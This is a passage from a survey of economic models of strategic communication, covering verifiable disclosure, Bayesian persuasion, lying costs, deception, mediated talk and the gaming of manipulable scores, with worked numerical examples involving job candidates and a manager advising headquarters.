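The argument assumes that the buyer responds sensibly to any report, even one she didn't expect. Without that assumption, there is another equilibrium, much like babbling, in which the seller tells her nothing and she ignores every report. Milgrom rules it out as unreasonable because she would have to disregard precise and relevant proof. The same reasoning can't rule out babbling in cheap talk, where the receiver isn't bound to accept the content of any message.

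The data have fixed meanings because something, such as a product demonstration or a law on truth in advertising, stops the salesman from misreporting them. The meaning of silence, however, depends on who chooses to stay silent, so it is determined in equilibrium, just as the meaning of a word is in Crawford and Sobel's model.

*A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) gives an example in which a job applicant needs both evidence and cheap talk. She may be unskilled, a financial analyst or an accountant, and a degree proves that she is skilled but not in which field. The firm has a finance job and an accounting job, and every applicant prefers the finance job. Half of all applicants are unskilled, and the firm loses so much from a bad match that it hires nobody on talk alone. A degree alone doesn't help, because the firm wouldn't know which job to give her. But a skilled applicant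 can show her degree and say which job she wants. In the best equilibrium, analysts always ask for finance, and accountants ask for finance half the time. The firm hires everyone who asks for accounting but only half of those who ask for finance. The degree keeps unskilled applicants out, and the request works as cheap talk among the skilled ones, much like the think tank's advice on the two reforms.

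### When the sender may have nothing to show

Unravelling requires the receiver to know that the sender has something to reveal. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested letting the amount of data be random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price. He answered that investors can't be sure a silent manager has such information.

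A simple version shows how this stops the unravelling. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q the sender has proof of her quality, and otherwise she has nothing and can't prove that she has nothing. Suppose senders with proof stay silent when their quality is below some cut-off t. The silent group then contains two kinds of people: those without proof, whose average quality is 1/2, and those hiding a quality below t, whose average is t/2. A sender exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent, so the average quality of the silent group must equal t:

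[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt] = t

which gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If three quarters of senders have proof, the cut-off is 1/3. Half of the silent senders have no proof, and the other half are hiding theirs. The receiver correctly estimates the silent senders' average quality at 1/3, but this underestimates those without proof, on average, and overestimates those hiding it. Unravelling stops because a sender just below 1/3 does better by staying silent than by revealing her quality. When everyone has proof (q = 1), the cut-off is 0 and everyone reveals. But even when 99% of senders have proof, the cut-off is 1/11, so about 9% of those with proof hide it.

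The same thing happens with the retaken test. Suppose half of the candidates took it once and half took it three times, and the employer can't tell which. A candidate with one "high" and two "low" results sends only the "high", and so does a candidate who took the test once and did well. A single "high" now means 0.55. The candidate who hid two "low" results gains, since her full record would have given her 0.18. The candidate who took the test once loses, since she would get 0.73 if the employer knew that it was her only try, but she can't prove it.

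### Designing the test in advance

A candidate who can take a test three times but show only one result has in effect chosen a new test, one that returns "high" for 99.2% of good candidates and 65.7% of bad ones. In *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) make the general point that deciding how to gather evidence, and then which item to show, amounts to choosing a probability distribution over what the receiver will see. The evidence available to the sender limits which distributions she can choose.

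*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) removes that limit but requires the sender to make a commitment. The sender can choose any probabilities for each message in each state, but the receiver sees this choice and the sender can't distort or conceal the resulting message. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation reveals the truth.

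The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of every 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge is exactly 50% sure that each of these 60 is guilty, and she convicts them all. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and her posterior probability of guilt is correct in every case.

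If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would announce an incriminating result for all 100 defendants. The judge would still put the chance of guilt at 30% and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow write that the sender's choice of signal "establishes the meaning of messages", and that this rules out babbling. The prosecutor chooses the joint distribution before he knows the result, and something must then stop him from departing from it. Their examples of such constraints include a Supreme Court ruling that requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the rule at major medical journals that researchers register a trial before enrolling anyone. A school that adopts a coarse grading policy is in a similar position.

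The commitment can be weaker than this. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcomes stay the same if the sender sees the result privately and may conceal it, as long as the receiver knows which investigation he chose and any message he sends is verifiable. This follows from unravelling, since a judge who knows about an investigation but hears nothing can assume that it cleared the defendant. A public register is also useful for this reason, even if it can't force anyone to publish, because it removes the uncertainty about whether results exist. In Dye's model, that uncertainty protects the silent sender. A record of how many times each candidate had taken the test would remove the same uncertainty for the employer.

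### Checking only how often each message comes

*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies how far seeing many messages from the same sender can substitute for commitment. The state changes over time, and in each period the sender observes it and sends a message. The receiver can't verify any individual message and never learns the true state, but can count how often each message arrives. The sender never learns what the receiver did, like a financial adviser who doesn't know whether a client followed the advice.

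Jain's main example is Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank, which gets 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform and 1 if he passes the first. In a single round, it can get at most 1 with cheap talk and 5/3 with full commitment. Suppose the two sides meet 300 times, and the lawmaker allows 200 recommendations of the second reform and 100 of the first. Once the think tank has used up one quota, he treats any further recommendation of that reform as a recommendation of the other. The think tank therefore collects 200 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 500 whatever it says in each round, an average of 5/3. Since it has nothing to gain by lying, it can recommend the second reform whenever that reform is good and in one third of the other cases. Each time it does, the lawmaker is 75% confident that the second reform is good, which is the confidence he needs to pass it. With quotas of 150 each, the think tank could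 always tell the truth and average 3/2.

Jain proves that a patient sender who doesn't care about the state can always get the full commitment payoff, or as close to it as desired, in this way. If she does care about the state, the commitment is only partial. She can still lie in any way that leaves the frequencies of her messages unchanged, since counting them would not reveal the lie. For example, a used-car seller might want to describe equal numbers of bad cars as good and good cars as bad, so that she sells the bad ones at a high price and keeps the good ones.

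In the hiring test, an employer who expects 55 "high" results from every 100 candidates would notice the retakers, who send 82. But a recruitment agency that reports the results could avoid notice by sending exactly 55. If 50 of the 100 candidates are good, anywhere from 5 to 50 of the 55 reported as "high" could be good, so the probability that a "high" candidate is good could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91. The employer has checked how common each message is and how common good candidates are, but not how often the "high" reports are about good candidates. When the state tends to persist from one period to the next, the receiver can also check which messages follow which, and Jain shows that this can expose some lies that a count would miss.

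The quotas also require some commitment from the receiver. Near the end of a block, the lawmaker may have to pass a reform he doesn't believe is good because the other quota has run out. Jain's notion of equilibrium allows this because the loss becomes negligible in long blocks. If the lawmaker instead did what looked best to him in every round, the quotas would have no effect. Jain cites a 2022 finding by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos that, under this stricter standard, repetition doesn't help such a sender at all when the states are independent from one round to the next.

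## Literal meaning, costly lies and credulous receivers

In the cheap-talk models so far, messages can follow any code that both sides know. But real listeners start from the words' literal meaning and then decide how far to believe them. Some economists have used literal meaning to judge which equilibria are plausible. Others have given it direct consequences by lowering the sender's payoff for false statements, or by adding senders who always tell the truth or receivers who believe whatever they hear.

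### Claims that vouch for themselves

Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) deals with players who share a language. The receiver understands even a statement it didn't expect, called a neologism, and only has to decide whether to believe it. Take some equilibrium and suppose the sender unexpectedly says "the state is in K", where K is a set of states. If the receiver believes her, it takes the action a(K), which is best given the prior restricted to K. The claim is self-signalling if

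K = {θ : in state θ, the sender prefers a(K) to her equilibrium outcome}

A claim is self-signalling if the senders who would gain by being believed are all those for whom it is true, and only those. A receiver who works this out has a good reason to believe the claim. An equilibrium passes Farrell's test of neologism-proofness only if no self-signalling claim is available.

Suppose Sally and Rayco are babbling, and Rayco gives her the undemanding job whatever she says. If she said "my ability is high" and Rayco believed her, she would get the demanding job. In the version where she wants the right job, she prefers the demanding one only if her ability is high, so the claim is self-signalling and babbling fails the test. In the version where she prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, she would gain from the claim even if her ability were low, so babbling survives. There is some evidence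 that the test predicts behaviour. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) found that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when that equilibrium passed the test.

But in some games no equilibrium passes. Suppose local conditions are equally likely to be poor (0) or good (1), headquarters wants capacity to match them, and the manager's bias is 0.6. When conditions are poor, she wants a capacity of 0.6, so she prefers 1 to 0. She would therefore always say that conditions are good, and the only equilibrium outcome is babbling, with headquarters choosing 0.5.

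If headquarters believed the claim "conditions are good", capacity would be 1 instead of 0.5. A manager facing good conditions would gain, because she wants 1.6. A manager facing poor conditions would lose, because she wants 0.6, which is 0.1 away from 0.5 but 0.4 away from 1. The claim is therefore self-signalling, so the only equilibrium fails the test.

The claim is less convincing than it first appears. If headquarters believes it, headquarters will infer that a manager who doesn't make it faces poor conditions, and will give her 0 instead of 0.5. She would then rather make the claim too, which makes it worthless again. The test changes the meaning of the new claim but not of the other messages. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, discusses a similar objection that Joseph Stiglitz raised against such tests for costly signals. Zeng's solution is to compare whole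 equilibria, so that a new reading of a message counts only if it belongs to another equilibrium. The manager's game has no other equilibrium outcome, so babbling would survive this test. In other games, however, Zeng's comparisons can form a cycle.

The same objection applies in the standard case from Crawford and Sobel with a bias of 0.05, where Farrell's test also rules out every equilibrium. In the most informative equilibrium, headquarters chooses a capacity of 0.733 after the top message. The claim "conditions are above 0.756" is self-signalling. If headquarters believed it, capacity would be 0.878, and exactly the managers with conditions above 0.756 would prefer that to 0.733. But the old top message would then come only from managers with conditions between 0.467 and 0.756. Headquarters would lower the capacity it chooses after that message to 0.611, and managers with conditions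 between 0.694 and 0.756 would start making the new claim too.

In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens (2011) adopt a more modest idea from Farrell. They separate understanding a message from believing it, so a receiver who understands a message can only believe its literal content or disregard it. This rules out the code in which Sally says "my ability is low" when it is high, but it doesn't create trust where the receiver has no reason for it. Every equilibrium in their used-car market is still uninformative, although they can rule out sellers saying "this is a lemon".

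### Paying to exaggerate

Literal meaning matters more directly if the sender loses something by lying. An auditor may catch her, she may have to spend time making false figures consistent, or she may dislike lying, as many people in laboratory experiments do.

The simplest case can be solved in a few lines. Let the state θ be any real number, and let the manager report a number m. Headquarters loses (a − θ)² as before. The manager loses (a − θ − b)², plus a lying cost of k(m − θ)². Suppose headquarters expects her to add y to the truth, and therefore subtracts y from whatever she reports. If she actually adds x, her total loss is

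(x − y − b)² + kx²

which is smallest when x = (y + b)/(1 + k). Headquarters' expectation is correct only if x = y, and this gives

x = y = b/k

Every report exceeds the truth by b/k, so headquarters subtracts b/k and chooses the right capacity. The manager reveals the state completely, although none of her reports is literally true. In cheap talk she could always gain by exaggerating a little more, but here, at b/k, the extra lying cost exactly cancels the gain from moving capacity closer to what she wants.

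Exaggerating gains her nothing, because capacity is what it would have been if she had told the truth and headquarters had believed her. She still bears a lying cost of k(b/k)², or b²/k. With a bias of 0.05 and k = 1, she adds 0.05 to her report and the lying cost is 0.0025. With k = 0.01, she adds 5 and the cost is 0.25. A lower k reduces the cost of a lie of any given size, but she exaggerates so much more that her total lying cost rises, growing without limit as k approaches zero.

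She would do worse by reporting honestly while headquarters still expects her to exaggerate. When k = 0.1, she normally adds 0.5 to the true state. If the state is 0.6 and she reports 0.6, headquarters subtracts 0.5 and chooses a capacity of 0.1. She saves 0.025 in lying costs, but the capacity is 0.55 below the one she wants.

A report of 1.1 therefore means "the state is 0.6", but only for this bias and this penalty for lying. If the penalty halves and headquarters goes on subtracting 0.5, the manager adds 0.524. Once headquarters notices and subtracts 0.524, she adds 0.546, and so on up to 1. At each step, headquarters would think its correction was right because it matched the latest records, but the manager would already be adding slightly more.

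Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, proved that fully revealing equilibria with inflated reports exist under much broader conditions, provided the state has no upper limit. In their worked example, the lowest state is 0. A sender in that state tells the truth, and inflation rises towards b/k as the state rises. With a bias of 0.05 and k = 0.1, inflation reaches half of its limit at a state of about 0.1 and nine tenths at about 0.7.

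### Reports with a ceiling

Most forms and rating scales have a highest possible answer. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik likewise limits both the state and the reported value to between 0 and 1. Each sender must claim a higher state than the true one to distinguish herself from senders with lower states, but near the top there are no high enough values left. Senders therefore cannot all reveal their states, however high the lying cost. In the equilibria Kartik studies, senders below some cut-off reveal their states through inflated reports, and everyone above it claims that the state is 1.

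With a bias of 0.05 and k = 0.25, the cut-off is about 0.80. When the state is below the cut-off, the manager overstates it by up to 0.2, and headquarters works out the state exactly. After a report of 1, headquarters knows only that the state is above 0.80, and chooses 0.90. Its expected loss is about 0.0007, compared with 0.0159 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. If headquarters let the manager set capacity, its loss would be b², or 0.0025, which is less than with cheap talk but more than with costly lies.

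Lying costs can also help where cheap talk conveys nothing, as happens at a bias of 0.25. If k is also 0.25, the manager reveals any state below about 0.275. But when the bias is at least k + 1/4, the manager claims the state is 1 whatever it really is, and headquarters learns nothing.

As the penalty for lying becomes very small, reports without a ceiling become ever more inflated but still reveal everything. If there is a ceiling, reports bunch at the top, and any remaining information has to come from how people phrase the same literal claim. With a bias of 0.05 and k below about 0.002, there is an equilibrium in which every manager reports 1 but chooses among three ways of phrasing it, which divide the states into the three intervals of the cheap-talk model. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives the example of a sales agent who hands in a formal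 forecast and remarks, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual". The remark carries no penalty, yet the manager may learn more from it than from the figure. Since real reports usually have a ceiling, the bunching case is probably the better guide to what happens when penalties are weak.

Kartik's 2009 model also connects cheap talk with disclosure models, in which senders can stay silent but can't lie. He lets senders stay silent at no cost and assumes that they all want to seem as high as possible. The receiver takes silence as a sign of the lowest state, so no sender gains by staying silent. In the equilibria he extends to this case, everyone claims to be at 1 when lying is nearly free, so their messages reveal nothing. As lying becomes prohibitively costly, these equilibria approach the complete, truthful disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom found.

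### Honest senders and naive receivers

Having some honest people can make words informative even if everyone else can lie without penalty. In the earlier example, 100 job candidates, half of them good, can write either "good" or "bad" on a form. Suppose 40% of both groups always tell the truth and the rest are strategic and want only to be hired. In one equilibrium, the strategic candidates all write "good". The 20 honest bad candidates write "bad", which leaves 80 who write "good", 50 of whom are good. Writing "good" therefore means that a candidate is good with probability 5/8, rather than 1/2 when everyone is strategic.

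Honest candidates also stop the words from swapping meanings. If "bad" led to the more favorable estimate, every strategic candidate would write it. Only honest good candidates would then write "good", so that word would be conclusive proof of quality, and the strategic candidates would switch to it.

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, adds honest senders and naive receivers to the same game. The strategic senders exaggerate and cluster on certain messages, and the strategic receivers become sceptical. A strategic receiver may even respond to a higher claim with a lower action. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, and all strategic senders above 0.8 claim to be at 1. The average state of senders making that claim is about 0.9, so a strategic receiver should choose about 0.9. If only honest senders claim 0.95, the receiver should believe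 them and choose 0.95. A strategic sender may still prefer to claim 1, because a naive receiver would take the claim literally and choose 1.

A naive receiver affects the sender much as a lying cost does, because exaggerating too much makes the receiver overshoot even what the sender wants. When the state is unbounded and the receiver is naive with probability q, Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the sender adds b/q to the truth. A strategic receiver subtracts this amount and gets the state right, while a naive one takes an action that is too high by b/q. This equilibrium requires only that the sender think the receiver might be naive.

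With a bias of 0.05 and a 10% chance of meeting a naive receiver, the sender exaggerates by 0.5. If the chance falls to 5%, she exaggerates by 1. Warning some receivers about exaggeration can leave the remaining believers worse off, because the sender must exaggerate more to have the same influence with fewer believers.

A financial analyst who writes for the whole market cares instead about the average response of many investors. If a share q of them are naive, he again adds b/q. The naive investors overshoot by b/q and the rest respond correctly, so the average response is too high by b, which is what he wants. In cheap talk with only strategic receivers, the sender's bias doesn't raise the average action. Kartik and colleagues use this difference to explain why a regulator might require banks to separate their research from their investment banking. If all investors were strategic, a bank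 would want to reduce the conflict of interest itself. When some are naive, the bank may profit from the conflict, and the rule protects the naive investors without affecting those who can already interpret the reports.

### Lying and deceiving

The inflated reports show that a false statement need not mislead anyone. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) defines the two terms separately. Suppose a message has the accepted meaning "the state is in K". It is true if the state is in K, and a lie if the sender knows that the state is not in K. It is the whole truth only if it names the exact state. These definitions don't depend on how the receiver reacts, but the definition of deception does. A sender deceives when she expects her message to leave the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have.

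The manager who adds 0.5 to every figure lies every time but doesn't deceive headquarters, which subtracts 0.5. If she reported 0.6 when the state was 0.6, she would be telling the truth, but headquarters would wrongly infer 0.1. In the hiring example, a bad candidate who takes the test three times and sends only her one "high" result doesn't lie, since the result is genuine. But she deceives a naive employer who assumes she took the test only once.

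In cheap talk, whether the sender lies can depend entirely on which message she uses for which states. A manager in the three-interval equilibrium could truthfully say "conditions are above 0.467" whenever they are. She could also rearrange her three messages so that she lies in every state, without changing the outcome. Sobel proves that senders in Crawford and Sobel's model can produce every equilibrium outcome by telling the truth, though not the whole truth in every state. They can also produce every informative outcome with a strategy that involves lying. The number of false statements therefore doesn't measure how much a receiver learns.

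### A yardstick only the sender sees

So far the lying cost has depended on the distance between the report and the true state. Many reports are instead judged against an internal standard, such as an auditor's checklist or an analyst's own valuation model. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, studies a sender who sees both the state and an internal score of this kind, and whose cost depends on how far her report is from the score. The receiver sees only the report.

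Suppose the state is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the internal score equals the state plus independent normal noise of the same size. The manager's bias is 1, and departing from the score costs her k times the squared distance. If headquarters could see the score itself, half of its uncertainty about the state, measured by the variance, would remain. Bertomeu's formulas give the following results for the manager's report, with both her payoff and her costs halved, as in his version:

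| Cost k | Share of the score's noise in the report | Average inflation | Uncertainty remaining | Manager's expected reporting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 0.05 | 48% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.62 | 28% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 9.1 | 1% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99 | 0.01% | 49 |

When departing from the score is costly, the manager stays close to it and passes on its errors. She corrects more of them as the cost falls, because although she wants capacity to be 1 higher than the right level in every state, she still wants it to follow the state rather than the score's errors. Headquarters can subtract the average inflation from her reports and is left with more accurate information. Stricter enforcement of the internal score would therefore make the reports look more honest but be less informative. The size of her bias affects the inflation and the costs, but not how uncertain headquarters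 remains.

At exactly k = 0 the report is cheap talk, and the manager can reveal only which interval contains the state. But as k approaches 0, the remaining uncertainty shrinks towards zero. Bertomeu extends this result beyond the normal case, but only for reports without a ceiling and with the added assumption that the equilibria converge smoothly as the cost vanishes. Where the scale has limits, reports can still bunch at the ends, as in Kartik's model. Few managers would accept a job that required them to inflate every figure by 99 and bear the large cost of doing so. The result shows why a very small cost of lying can't be treated as zero in theory, but it is a poor reason to lower that cost in practice.

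Bertomeu also finds that reports can be informative when the internal score is unrelated to the state. Senders in higher states gain more from raising the receiver's action, so their reports may depart further from the same score. In the normal example, though, a linear equilibrium is informative in this way only at one exact combination of cost and noise. If the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough, both do better with cheap talk alone than by combining it with a report tied to the score.

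Internal scores also matter for the difference between lying and deceiving. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) gives each its own penalty. The sender, like a job applicant, wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. The literally truthful message is an imperfect measure of what she knows, as grades and qualifications are of ability. She incurs a lying penalty, with weight c, for departing from that message, and a deception penalty, with weight e, when the receiver's estimate differs from her own belief.

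Without a deception penalty, the sender has no reason to correct errors in the literal message. She adds the same amount to it whatever her ability, and the receiver subtracts that amount. A higher lying penalty makes her exaggerate less but doesn't make her message more informative. If the errors vary as much as ability does, half of the uncertainty about her ability remains, however small or large the lying penalty is.

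A deception penalty gives her a reason to want the receiver's estimate to be accurate. If P is that estimate and θ is her true ability, she now maximizes P − (e/2)(P − θ)². This is equivalent to minimizing (P − θ − 1/e)², so she behaves like an adviser with a bias of 1/e. When e = 1, her reports follow the table above, with c in place of k. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that, in linear equilibria, a higher deception penalty makes reports more informative and more inflated, and a higher lying penalty does the opposite as long as there is some deception penalty.

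They also look for penalties that lead the sender to reveal nearly everything while keeping her expected cost finite. If the penalty for lying is close to zero, her costs grow without limit. The best combination is a very high penalty for deception and a moderate one for lying, which keeps her expected cost finite, though that cost is larger when the literal language is less precise. Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A court or an employer can identify a lie by comparing the statement with an agreed standard, but to punish deception it must find out what the listener came to believe and what the speaker knew.

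## Automated scores that people respond to

An employer that can't punish deception can still be deceived when software scores the applications, because candidates choose what to submit. The software applies the same rule to everybody, and the employer can test how reliably it does so. But the rule only determines how an application is scored, not how well it reflects the candidate's quality.

### Two links

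Write x for what the candidate submits and s for the score. The probability of each score in each state is then

P(s | θ) = sum over x of P(x | θ) × P(s | x)

Candidates choose the first link, P(x | θ), which is how often people of each quality submit each kind of application. The algorithm determines the second link, P(s | x), which is how often each kind of application gets each score. With private retakes the order was reversed, because the test determined how quality led to results and the candidate then chose which result to send.

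Suppose the software gives "high" to 80% of polished applications and 30% of plain ones. At first, all good candidates write polished applications and bad candidates can't, so "high" means "good with probability 8/11", as with the original test. Then a free tool appears that lets anyone write a polished application. Every candidate uses it, because a polished application raises the chance of a "high" from 30% to 80%, and either score then means "good with probability 1/2".

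An engineer who tested the software on polished and plain applications would still find rates of 80% and 30%. The employer can discover the problem only by comparing recent candidates' scores with how good those candidates turn out to be.

A cleverer algorithm would not help if every submission is free and every candidate wants the employer's estimate of her quality to be as high as possible. As with cheap talk, all submissions in use must then lead to the same estimate on average, so good and bad candidates do equally well. But if an employer that interprets scores correctly gave higher estimates for some scores, better candidates would tend to get those scores and would therefore do better on average. This is a contradiction, so every score must lead to the same estimate. The proof also covers algorithms that add random noise. It assumes that candidates know which submissions score well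 or can find out by trial and error.

### Noise that makes talk possible

Noise can help if the sender doesn't always want a higher action. Suppose the manager who advises headquarters on capacity has a bias of 0.3. In a single round of direct talk she can convey nothing, and headquarters' expected loss is 0.083. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out how much a neutral mediator could improve on this. The mediator hears the manager's report in private and recommends a capacity, which headquarters can ignore. For a bias b of up to 1/2, the lowest expected loss any mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.070 here.

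Under one of the best rules, the mediator recommends a capacity of 0.30 if the manager reports a state below 0.133. If she reports a higher state, the mediator recommends 0.567 with a probability of about 87% and 0.30 the rest of the time. Headquarters follows both recommendations because the average state given each recommendation equals the recommended capacity.

Without the noise, this would fail, because headquarters would respond to a state below 0.133 by choosing 0.067. A manager in state 0.1 wants 0.4, which is closer to 0.567 than to 0.067, so she would claim a higher state. With the noise, higher states make up nearly half of the cases in which the mediator recommends 0.30. This raises the capacity that follows a low report enough for managers in low states to accept it. A manager at 0.133 wants 0.433, exactly halfway between the two recommendations.

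Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who only relayed or censored reports would be useless, since the manager could do the same herself. Blume, Board and Kawamura had earlier proposed this rule as a faulty line that sometimes loses the manager's message and delivers a random one instead.

How much a mediator helps depends on the bias. At a bias of 0.05, the best mediator reduces headquarters' loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158, and at 1/2 or more no mediator can help. Several rounds of direct talk can also do better than one. Known equilibria with several rounds do better than silence for biases up to about 0.354, but for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no finite number of rounds does as well as the best mediator. Headquarters gains more if it can commit to a rule in advance. With a bias of 0.3, its best commitment is to let the manager choose any capacity up to 0.7, which gives a loss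 of 0.054 without noise.

Scoring software could provide useful noise by accident. Suppose a program sorts the manager's reports into "low" and "high" and misclassifies 10% of each at random. There is an equilibrium in which headquarters' loss is about 0.072, nearly as low as with the best mediator. If the program misclassifies 40%, the loss is about 0.082, only slightly lower than if the manager said nothing. The manager and headquarters must both know the error rate, and the errors must be unpredictable. If the manager knew which phrases the program misclassified, she would choose her words accordingly, and the program would add nothing to direct talk. A designer who wanted only an accurate program would have no reason to produce the right amount of error. No amount of error would help with a job applicant who always wants a higher estimate.

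The same caution applies to AI assistants that carry messages between colleagues. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two managers who report local conditions and their own preferences through an assistant that also knows the firm's forecast. If the assistant forwards their reports unchanged, the result is the same as if the managers had the same forecast and talked directly. Any benefit comes from how the firm commits to disclosing the forecast. As in Jain and Roy's model, a precise forecast of strong conditions can make the managers' reports less credible, so the firm may do better with a vaguer one, at least when coordination matters little. A human go-between with the same information and commitment could do this equally well.

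Sometimes no mediator can help parties share what they know, even though they would gain from sharing it. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study cases in which the informed parties also act, such as competing firms that report to a pricing service and then set their own prices. If each firm privately knows its own cost, no mediator can make the reports informative. High-cost firms want to charge more, but they gain less when rivals charge more, because they earn less on each sale. If each firm instead privately knows how strong its demand is, a mediator may succeed, but only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

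### When gaming takes effort

Few scores can be improved without effort. A borrower can open or close accounts to raise a credit score, and a website's owner can rewrite its text to rank higher in search results, but some people are better at this than others. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how a receiver should use such data.

Suppose the receiver sees one number for each person, called a feature, such as a rating of her written application. Without gaming, it would equal her quality θ. She can raise it by d at a cost of d²/(2γ), where γ is her gaming ability. The receiver's estimate of her quality is w times the feature, so the increase gains her wd. The best choice is d = wγ, and the feature becomes

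θ + wγ

The more weight the receiver puts on the feature, the more people game it. The receiver can subtract average gaming, just as headquarters subtracted the manager's usual exaggeration. If everyone were equally good at gaming, the receiver would then learn θ exactly. But people differ in this skill, so the receiver can't distinguish a good candidate from a mediocre one who is skilled at gaming.

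Measure quality and gaming ability from their averages, and suppose that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The receiver's error is w(θ + wγ) − θ, and its expected square is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first part of this loss comes from responding too little to quality, and the second comes from responding to gaming.

Before anyone uses the feature for decisions, nobody games it, and it equals quality exactly. A receiver that studies data from that period will choose a weight of 1 and expect no error. Once people respond, the receiver's loss is 1 if it still uses that weight, the same as if it had ignored the feature and given everyone the average estimate. Half of the feature's variation still reflects quality, so a receiver that halved the weight would have a loss of only 0.5 if people went on gaming as before.

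The natural remedy is to collect new data and estimate the weight again. When people are responding to a weight w, the new data recommend 1/(1 + w²). But people then respond to the new weight, and the data change again:

| Weight in use | Loss once people respond | Weight the new data recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.800 |
| 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.610 |
| 0.610 | 0.291 | 0.729 |
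| 0.729 | 0.356 | 0.653 |
| 0.682 (where the process settles) | 0.318 | 0.682 |

At 0.682 the weight is consistent with the behaviour it causes, so the receiver interprets the feature correctly. But the receiver's loss is lower at 0.610, a weight it passes through on the way to 0.682. It doesn't stay there because a higher weight fits the latest data better.

The best weight is 0.590, which gives a loss of 0.289. The loss has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain even if the receiver interpreted the feature perfectly, and the second is the extra error from interpreting it imperfectly. At a weight of 0.682, the first part is 0.318 and the second is zero. At 0.590, people game less, so the first part falls to 0.258, while the second rises to only 0.031. Frankel and Kartik show that this pattern is general in their model. Moving slightly below the self-consistent weight reduces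 gaming straight away but adds almost no interpretation error at first, because the receiver starts from the best possible interpretation.

The receiver will be tempted to move away from a weight of 0.590. The weight that best fits the data it collects there is 0.742, and switching to that would reduce its loss to 0.258 if people didn't react. But they would react, and the loss would rise to about 0.370. A dominant search engine may be able to keep the lower weight. Banks that compete for borrowers will find this harder, because any bank that used credit data less than its rivals would be at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the self-consistent weight as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and the lower weight as a possible aim for regulation.

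Higher stakes make the feature less useful. If people respond twice as strongly to any given weight, the self-consistent weight falls to 0.5 and the loss there rises to 0.50, while the best committed weight is about 0.42, with a loss of 0.46. There can be several self-consistent weights when gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated. For example, sellers of poor products may be especially willing to buy fake reviews. The best weight is still lower than every positive self-consistent weight, but it can be above 1. The advice can reverse if the receiver values gaming ability for its own sake. A college might value it if students who are good at preparing for the entrance test are also good at preparing for later exams.

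Computer scientists study the same feedback as performative prediction, the subject of a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) describes this field as the study of how a rule, once in use, changes the data it applies to. The example shows why retraining a model until its predictions are accurate again is not enough. A weight of 0.682 passes every accuracy test on current data, but the receiver would do better with 0.590.

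### A committed score and a free receiver

Companies that produce scores usually don't make the decisions based on them. For example, a credit-scoring company can commit to a formula, but each bank decides how to use the score. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2024) asks what such a scorer can achieve if it wants the receiver's decisions to be as accurate as possible.

If there is only one feature, the scorer can achieve nothing by underweighting it. Suppose the scorer reports 0.590 times the feature to limit gaming. A receiver who knows the formula can recover the feature and apply the weight that best fits the data, which is 0.742 at first. People foresee this and game more, and the weight settles at 0.682 again. The lower weight limits gaming only if the receiver itself is committed to using it.

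When the score combines several features, the receiver can no longer undo the formula. Suppose the employer also has the result of a supervised test, which candidates can't game but which equals their quality plus random error with a variance of 1. The written application works as before. Applying Ball's approach to this case gives three outcomes, depending on who can commit:

| Arrangement | Weight on test | Weight on application | Receiver's loss |
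|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver sees both features, no commitment | 0.205 | 0.590 | 0.205 |
| Scorer commits to a formula, receiver sees only the score | 0.285 | 0.522 | 0.193 |
| Receiver commits to its decision rule | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.188 |

(The application's weight of 0.590 in the first row matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.) The scorer gives the application less weight than the employer would, which discourages gaming, and gives the test more weight to compensate. If the employer could see the two features separately, it would raise the application's weight to about 0.65 and reduce the test's to about 0.18. But it sees only the total, which is correct on average. Candidates with a score of 1, for example, have an average quality of 1, so the employer's best response is to use the score as its estimate of a candidate's quality.

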